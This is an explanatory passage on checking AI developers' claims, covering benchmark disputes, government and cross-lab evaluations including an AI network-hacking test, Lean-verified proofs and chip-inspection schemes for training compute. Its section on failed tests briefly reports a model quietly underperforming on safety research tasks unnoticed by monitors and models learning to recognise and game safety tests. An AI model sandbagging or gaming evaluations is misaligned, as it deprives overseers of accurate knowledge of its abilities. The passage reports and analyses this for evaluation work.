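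The version of the model and its computing budget matter too. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives results for o3-preview, the version ARC Prize tested in December, and for the version that customers received.

| Model | Computing budget | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | low | 76% |
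| o3-preview, December 2024 | high | 88% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | low | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | medium | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | high | not enough answers |

OpenAI told the foundation that these were different models and that customers could not buy as much computing as o3-preview had used. "Low" therefore referred to different computing budgets in the two tests.

The missing score shows how much the marking rules can matter. On the high setting, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, and 82 per cent of those answers were right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the score to about 30 per cent. The foundation reported neither figure as an official score. It had noticed that the model was most likely to be right on the tasks it finished first, so the 37 were not a fair sample.

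A model can also score well because it has seen the test. Suppose that a fraction f of the questions leaked into its training data and that it remembers all of those answers. If it would otherwise solve a share a of the questions, then:

score = f + (1 − f) × a

A model that can solve 20 per cent of a test's questions would score 40 per cent if it had already seen the answers to a quarter of all the questions. Testers keep some questions secret to prevent this. OpenAI said it had trained o3-preview on 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The foundation scored the model on tasks with restricted access, so the training was probably more like practising on past exam papers than seeing the answers. However, it still made the comparison with models that had not been trained on the dataset less fair.

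### The gap in o3's mathematics score

OpenAI also reported in December 2024 that o3 had solved slightly more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, when no other available model had solved more than 2 per cent. For four months outsiders could not use o3 to check this. On 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), Epoch AI published its own test of the released model, which had solved about 10 per cent.

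This gap of 15 percentage points was too large to be chance. OpenAI's score came from a set of 180 problems, of which the model solved roughly 45, and Epoch AI's came from a newer set of 290, of which it solved roughly 29. Sampling error would typically move the first score by about 3 percentage points and the second by about 2.

The change of problems probably wasn't the whole explanation either. If the newer set included all the older problems, a model that still solved the original 45 would have scored at least 15.5 per cent, even if it failed every new problem.

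Most of the difference probably came from the model and its computing budget. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the company had optimised the released model to be cheaper to run and more useful in general. The ARC Prize results also support this explanation, since the released o3 scored well below o3-preview on a different benchmark. OpenAI's December chart had also shown a lower score, close to what Epoch AI later found, for a less demanding way of running the model. OpenAI's figure of 25 per cent may therefore have been accurate for a model and computing budget that customers never got.

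The dispute was worse because OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing as a secret set. The contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying for them.

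In a LessWrong discussion titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but said the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept to the agreement.

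The 50 secret solutions offered a partial check, because a model that had memorised the other 250 answers should do much better on those problems than on the secret ones. But with only 50 secret solutions, the two scores of a model that solves about a quarter of each set could differ by 13 percentage points by chance. The check could therefore detect a model that had memorised most of the 250 answers, but not one that had gained five points from a few leaks.

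There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. The released model's low score is slight evidence against this, because a cut in the computing budget should have reduced its ability to recall memorised answers less than its ability to do difficult reasoning.

### What changed after the o3 dispute

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. It now discloses on its FrontierMath page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of it. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had found errors in 42 per cent of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. Both scores for o3 came from uncorrected versions of the benchmark, so a model could have lost points for giving a correct answer.

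OpenAI now adds more caveats to its scores. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 had footnotes on individual benchmarks and a general warning that each score was "the maximum at any effort". But Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that several scores had changed on launch day and afterwards.

Tier 4, the hardest section of FrontierMath, shows how small some of these changes were. Two of its 43 problems are public, so in a test on the 41 private ones, each is worth 2.4 percentage points. OpenAI's 97.6 per cent for Astra means 40 correct answers out of 41. The table converts the scores OpenAI showed for two other models in the same way.

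| Model | First version | Later on launch day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 87.8% (36 right) | 78% (32 right) | 83% (34 right) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% (34 right) | 80.5% (33 right) | 83% (34 right) |

OpenAI had briefly cut its competitor's score by four problems, which made Astra's lead look larger. This does not show that OpenAI was trying to mislead anyone, since its own older model also lost a point and its revisions to a medical benchmark raised the scores of two Anthropic models. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the performance customers could get.

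OpenAI repeated the mistake with o3 when it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking benchmark from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent. It then said it might reverse the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the technical document published with Astra did not give the number of questions in OpenAI's own test for false statements. Without that number, readers cannot calculate the score's sampling error.

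### The Llama 4 that Meta did not release

LMArena ranks models by popularity. A visitor to its website types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into ratings, which predict how often one model will beat another:

expected share of votes = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference in rating ÷ 400))

A 100-point lead in rating corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of the votes. Visitors often cannot tell whether an answer is correct, so a developer can raise a model's rating by making its answers friendlier or longer without making the model better at solving problems.

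On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and announced that it had scored 1,417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. Meta mentioned in the announcement that an "experimental chat version" had earned the rating, but many readers thought the score belonged to the model they could download. People who tried the released model soon noticed that it wrote in a different style from the version on LMArena.

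LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, with the answers and votes, and added the released model to its ranking, where it came 32nd. Because Meta had released that model's weights, anyone could run it on the same questions and compare its answers with the published ones without Meta's help.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. It also said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's rules did not match what it expected from developers, and it changed the rules to make its results fairer and easier to reproduce. According to Forlini, Meta denied boosting the scores artificially, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the benchmark results.

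Later that month, researchers who studied LMArena's data also found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before the launch. Testing many variants and publishing the best one raises a score even if they are equally good, because one of them will be lucky. If each rating has a typical error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. That adds only about three votes in every hundred, so luck alone could not explain a fall from second to 32nd. The larger problem was probably that Meta had learned what voters liked and entered a model tuned to provide it.

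### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

Competitors have the skills to test each other's models well. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had agreed to run on each other's models. OpenAI's researchers tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Customers could already use all six models, but each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the other's testers. The testers looked more at how the models behaved, such as whether they would help with a dangerous request, than at how capable they were.

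In OpenAI's tests for false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, so they made few errors. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of the questions and made more errors. Which models rank higher depends on the scoring rule. Suppose one model answers 20 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses the rest, while another gets 50 right and 50 wrong. The second wins if only correct answers count, but the first wins if each error loses a point. A company that wanted to flatter its own model could choose the rule that favoured that model.

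Each company published some findings that favoured the other. OpenAI reported that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. It was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more likely to help with misuse.

Results that a rival did not want to find deserve extra weight, as William Pickering's testimony about Luna 1 did. Anthropic's criticism of GPT-4o deserves less weight, though Anthropic did not criticise everything OpenAI made. Both companies also benefited from looking open and careful, and each chose its own tests. Anthropic's researchers had designed their tests while working with Claude, so the tests may have been better at revealing faults in models that resembled it.

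Outsiders could rerun many of these tests while the models were on sale, but not with the relaxed safeguards. Their access also depended on the two companies' terms. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety tests.

### The United States tests Chinese models

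The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an assessment of DeepSeek at the end of September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with several American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American models scored higher on almost all of them, and in software engineering and cybersecurity they solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1.

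The differences in safety were much larger. CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's training. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of these requests, and the American models complied with 8 per cent.

CAISI had an obvious interest in the outcome. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the report as evidence of American superiority and warned against relying on foreign AI. CAISI's choice of benchmarks and comparison models could have favoured the American side even if its staff carried out every test correctly.

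But the testers ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights on computers that DeepSeek did not control, so DeepSeek could not have given them a special version or seen their questions. Anyone else with enough computing power, including critics in China, could download the same files and repeat the tests that used public questions, which protects against bias better than the testers' good intentions do.

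A more recent assessment is harder to repeat. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a study of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It describes tests on ExploitBench, in which a model is given a known software flaw and has to develop a working attack that uses it. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the best American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

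The American models were unnamed, so someone with access to Kimi K3 could test it but would not know which models to compare it with. British participation makes national bias less likely, though Britain is an American ally and AISI depends on American companies for early access to their models.

That autumn, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found a smaller gap, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth in the firm's general ranking, three points behind the best American model, and DeepSeek came second in its cybersecurity test. These results do not contradict the government study, because the models were newer and the tests were different, but they make it risky to treat the July gap as lasting.

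AISI has also measured the gap in months. In its 2025 tests of hacking ability, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones, and AISI later found a smaller lag. It warned that this did not predict how quickly open-weight models would match the stronger closed models of spring 2026. A lag in months can be more informative than a difference in scores because it depends less on how hard the test questions are.

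### A test network with no planted weakness

AISI's most demanding hacking test so far is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI staff had left a weak route for the model to find in earlier networks of this kind, but they left none in this one. They wanted to find out whether a model can discover and use an attack path by itself, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the network and built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

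AISI published the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A fault in the computer system cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The figures of five hours and $50 in many headlines came from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took about a third of the model's median time.

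Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model could do this reliably. A model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent would achieve such a run less than one time in twenty. AISI's staff also saw the two Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, behaviour they had not seen in earlier tests.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that nobody was defending the network while the models worked. A setup mistake also gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, similar to that of an intruder who was already inside but had no passwords. AISI plans to test entry from outside and movement within the network separately in the next version. The network was smaller than most real ones, which gave the models less to search but also fewer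 ways in.

OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. Both Astra models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking requests. This was the right arrangement for measuring ability, because a refusal would show only that the safeguards worked. But AISI warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them.

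AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation for this check, because the company had to supply the model and remove the safeguards. A model that could not break into the network would have failed regardless of OpenAI's claims, so AISI did not have to trust the company for the main result, but it did have to trust that the model it tested was the one OpenAI later sold. Outsiders could compare two versions of Llama 4 because one was public and had no filters. Ordinary customers cannot make that comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra, because the public version refuses much of the work that Zero Energy requires. OpenAI offers a more permissive version to approved security specialists, but they do not have AISI's network.

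OpenAI also had reasons both to want a high score and to avoid one. It had already rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level of risk, and AISI's results supported that rating. The rating brings restrictions on sales and unwelcome attention from governments, but it advertises the model's power.

A second outside tester found a similar improvement. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the success rates:

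| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, and the newer model did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. Either Irregular's labels do not match how hard the tasks are for these models, or there were too few tasks to give precise rates. It is safer to conclude that the newer model improved on the older one than to rely on any single score.

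### When a model fails a test

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in Zero Energy are weaker evidence than the other models' successes. With a true success rate of 20 per cent, Sol would still fail all of twelve attempts about 7 per cent of the time. AISI said Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, and warned that even the successful results were "a floor, not a ceiling". A failed test can be a false negative, as Jodrell Bank's search for Luna 1 was, and a better-equipped tester may find an ability that the first one missed.

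A model may also perform below its ability. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found the model had quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

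Testers can reduce the chance of a false negative by trying several harnesses, allowing more attempts and, where they have the weights, training the model further on similar tasks. If extra training quickly produces a high score, the model probably had most of the ability already. Testers need the developer's permission to train a closed model, and before a release they may have only a few days. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, too few to find out what the model would achieve in a week.

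## Unreleased models judged by the work they produce

Anyone can check some kinds of work without knowing who did it or how. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly needed "three years of Sundays" to find the two factors, but a reader can confirm them with one multiplication.

AI companies can offer this kind of evidence for models that nobody else can use. In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a method that its AlphaEvolve system had found for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers. It needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Outsiders had no access to AlphaEvolve, but they could check algebraically that the 48 products gave all 16 entries of the answer.

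A program that has to work on infinitely many inputs is harder to check, because a million successful tests can miss an input on which it fails. A mathematical proof covers every case, but human referees may need months to read a long one, and they can overlook a mistake. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, attracts new claimed proofs every year. Almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

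### What Lean checks

The theorem prover Lean, which dates from 2013, reduces the need to check proofs repeatedly by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in the Lean language, and the software breaks the proof into elementary logical steps. A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics.

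People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His two lines of Lean seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem: if n is at least 3, no natural numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

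That mistake would do little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. For example, if someone wrongly defined a function so that it never equalled zero, a theorem about where all its zeros lie would be trivial to prove.

The code may also prove less than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that had code and found about 38 for which the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the main theorems.

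Another danger is that a proof may rest on an unproved assumption, since Lean lets an author add a new axiom or write "sorry" where a proof is missing. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and that list includes both kinds of gap. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms.

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous writer Sonny tests what each check catches, using seven tiny files that Lean compiled without errors. Six were deceptive. Three of these used misleading definitions or types and passed every automatic check, so only a person reading them could find the problem. The list of axioms exposed two others. The sixth made Lean skip its kernel, and a separate check exposed it.

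The kernel could have a bug that lets a false step through. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent would exploit one instead of finding a real proof. He had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people. Breitner wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

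### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. The points where the function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2.

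On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper.

The theorem is short. In words, the Lean version is that for every complex number s other than 1 and the negative even numbers, if the zeta function is zero at s, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are the well-understood zeros. The function has no proper value at 1, but Lean requires it to have one, so the statement leaves that point out.

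This statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library; Alpöge did not write it. Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof, so Anthropic could not have worded it to suit Claude's argument. The same project had proved Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers, which would have been difficult with faulty definitions.

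The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof. Two programs confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one stated in Mathlib. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. The export they checked contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in Anthropic's files could have interfered with them.

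Lean's developers, who have an interest in their software's reputation, endorsed this statement. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, ran separate checks on his university's computers and reported the results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The results cover five theorems because the proof also settles the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function.

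| Check | Problem it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | missing or broken parts | all 175,187 compiled |
| List the axioms | unproved assumptions | only the three standard ones |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | steps that had bypassed the kernel | all accepted |
| Run a second kernel, nanoda | a bug in Lean's own kernel | 1,484,729 definitions and results, no errors |

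Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Anthropic's own product helped test its claim. This matters little, because he published his scripts and other people, including Andrew Sutherland at MIT, reached the same result on their own machines.

Access to a large enough computer can be a bigger obstacle. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), an internal Anthropic model completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof, which was 13 million lines long, but his computer ran out of memory. He could compile it only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A doubter could have objected that Anthropic controlled that machine, an objection that does not apply to Rubinstein's checks.

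On 25 November Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein checked this version too, and six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. The statement being proved must also express the hypothesis correctly, but experts had examined it long before anyone had a proof. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, and people can accept that without trusting Anthropic.

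Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof well. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with three companies' AI tools, reduces the argument to thirteen statements that the guide does not prove. Alpöge admitted he was publishing a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press he did not understand it yet either, but that the computer was "way pickier than I am" (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*).

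### Where the ECDSA seeds came from

A month earlier, Anthropic had announced a result that outsiders could check with much less computing. It concerned ECDSA, a method for digital signatures, which computers use to confirm that a message or software comes from the right sender.

ECDSA uses an elliptic curve, which is defined by an equation with fixed numbers. For a US standard adopted in 2000, the National Security Agency supplied numbers called seeds, and a public procedure turned each seed into a curve. Anyone could repeat that procedure, but the agency did not explain where the seeds came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

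Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traces the curves' seeds to an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the clock. Human searchers had been following an agency employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

A coincidence is practically impossible. Each seed is 160 bits long, so it has 2^160, or about 1.5 × 10^48, possible values. If the clock counted seconds, ten years would give about 3 × 10^8 starting values. The chance that the wrong generator would produce a given seed from any of them is:

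(3 × 10^8) ÷ (1.5 × 10^48) = 2 × 10^−40

Even if Claude had tried a billion generators, the chance of a false match would be 2 × 10^−31, so the number of failed attempts is no reason to doubt the answer. Anyone who knows the generator and the starting time can confirm the answer with one run.

The answer makes a backdoor much less plausible, though the agency could in theory have chosen among starting times. A year has about 32 million seconds, so by trying them all the agency could have found a curve with a weakness that affects one in several million, but probably not one with a much rarer weakness.

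Anthropic also said the model had needed less than half an hour for the search. Valsorda's reproduction does not test that claim, because it would have worked even if the search had taken a month.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

Other work needs human judges. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems, each worth seven points. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems and scored 35 out of 42. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary English, so people had to mark them.

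OpenAI had three former medallists mark the proofs separately and then agree on the scores. Google DeepMind submitted its proofs to the official coordinators, who also mark the students' work. The difference mattered because OpenAI's markers gave its model 35, the minimum for a gold medal that year, and if they had been generous by one point, the model would have deserved silver.

OpenAI published its proofs, so any mathematician could mark them again. The main advantage of the official marking was that the coordinators held DeepMind's model to the same standard as the students. Doubts about OpenAI's markers gave more reason to question the medal than to question whether the model had produced good proofs.

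Even the official markers checked only the answers. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organisation could not confirm how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped the models, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

### How Anthropic got the Riemann proof

The same questions remain open for the Riemann hypothesis. Everything known about how much people contributed comes from Alpöge, whose note Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge wrote that he had the idea of combining two approaches that already worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to a situation resembling that setting. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with a crucial choice about how long one of the proof's constructions should be.

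Alpöge gave Claude much of the credit, which is notable because mathematicians usually want credit for their discoveries. But he works for the company that sells Claude, and he made the announcement the day after the company's shares began trading. He also had much more expertise than most users, and someone with the same model but no training in number theory might not have found the right starting point.

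Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. A competitor's AI may therefore also have contributed. Outsiders cannot measure any of these contributions from his note. They would need the full record of his conversations with Claude, and he says his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages.

A similar question arose over the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced in September that its technology had been key to solving a famous problem about them. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent a year on the same problem, partly with OpenAI's programming tool Codex. According to a post in *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI might have trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and asked the company about it. A Lean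 check cannot show whether it did, because a proof's validity does not depend on where its ideas came from. OpenAI's training records would be much better evidence.

Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing he used, according to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). The length of the proof is no help in estimating it. Suppose that a line of Lean takes 15 tokens, and that the model has 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's guess for some of the Claude Opus 4 models. Writing out the proof once would then take:

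17 million × 15 × 2 × 450 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent utilisation, could do this in about 160 hours, which would cost $320 at $2 an hour. But this estimate leaves out everything that Claude read, tried and threw away, and the full search could easily have cost thousands of times as much.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) did report one failed attempt, in which a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude instead proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous best of 41.6 per cent. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. It had a good reason to publish this failure, because the partial result was impressive in itself. Companies have much less reason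 to report attempts that produce nothing, and the Soviet Union likewise kept quiet about the three Moon rockets it lost before Luna 1.

Automatic checking makes this gap more important. A company can let a model write thousands of proofs and keep the one that Lean accepts. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 3,000 attempts have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one valid proof. The theorem would be just as true, but a customer who made only one attempt would almost certainly not get a valid proof. The choice of problems raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's 722 papers are evidence that its models can do a great deal of mathematics, but readers cannot tell from them how many other problems the models failed to solve.

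A proof in number theory also doesn't show how well the model would do at other work. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, including improving AI itself. These views are compatible for mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can reject a bad answer at once. A wedding plan has no such test, so someone who wants to know whether Claude can plan a wedding well has to ask it for some plans.

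## Proposed checks in which the developer supplies the evidence

Luna 1 had to transmit for its makers to learn anything from it, and anyone with a suitable antenna could listen. A training run takes place inside a building, and its electricity use and heat do not identify it. To find out what the chips were computing, outsiders need evidence from the developer that they can test themselves, as Jodrell Bank could test the directions that Moscow sent for Luna 2.

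Researchers have designed several checks in which the developer supplies the evidence. They designed them mostly for governments that might want to limit training compute and would have to deal with companies or other countries that cheat. But the same methods would help an honest developer whose claim people doubt.

### Snapshots and training records

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early and detailed design. (Chinchilla was a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) It has five steps:

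1. Chips save snapshots. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of the weights. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it and copies that part to the developer's storage. The software also calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and stores it where the developer cannot change it.
2. The developer keeps a training record. This contains the training text in order, the settings, the starting seed and full copies of the model at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
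3. Inspectors pick chips at random from an international register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the weights that match it and the training record that led to them.
5. Inspectors rerun a few stretches of the record. They start from one checkpoint, train on the recorded text, and see whether they arrive close to the next checkpoint. Small differences between machines rule out an exact match.

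The snapshots have to come at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just beforehand. Each snapshot identifies the run it came from. Even if the inspectors rounded every weight to a single bit, one chip's part of the model could take more than 2^1,000,000 different values, so a snapshot would not match an unrelated run by accident.

If the record is genuine, inspectors can work out the training compute from it, search the text for forbidden material and test the finished model. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as auditors do when a company will not show its accounts.

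### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a company owns 100,000 chips and used 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a run it kept secret. If they were H100s working for 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation, they could perform about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek's V3 needed. A single random inspection would have only a 1 per cent chance of picking one of these chips, but the chance grows quickly with more inspections. The formula for repeated attempts at a benchmark problem applies here too, with p = 0.01 and k = 300:

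1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

So 300 inspections would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the chips used in the secret run. The same number would be enough for a company with 10 million chips if the run used 1 per cent of them. But if it used only 1,000 of the 10 million, inspectors would need about 30,000 inspections to have the same chance.

The example assumes that every chip in the secret run holds a snapshot of it. Shavit suggests an average of one snapshot every ten days. After 30 days of the run, about 5 per cent of the chips would have no snapshot, and the chance of detection would fall from 95 to 94 per cent. If the run lasted only ten days, 37 per cent would have none, and the chance of detection would fall to 85 per cent.

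Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. The table shows some of his results for H100s.

| Training compute | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

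He also estimated how many inspectors it would take to find a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, assuming 10 million chips three times as fast as the H100. The work would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each could check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The figure of 10 million chips may now be too low, since the New Carlisle site alone could power about 710,000 H100s.

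His guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the legal limit. A snapshot from the first half of a run twice the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit. Inspectors can solve this by searching for runs half as large as the limit.

Better algorithms make the search harder. If a developer needs only a third of the compute to reach the same ability, it can use a third as many chips, and inspectors have to check about three times as many chips to find one that was used. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that this is already a practical problem.

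### Forged records

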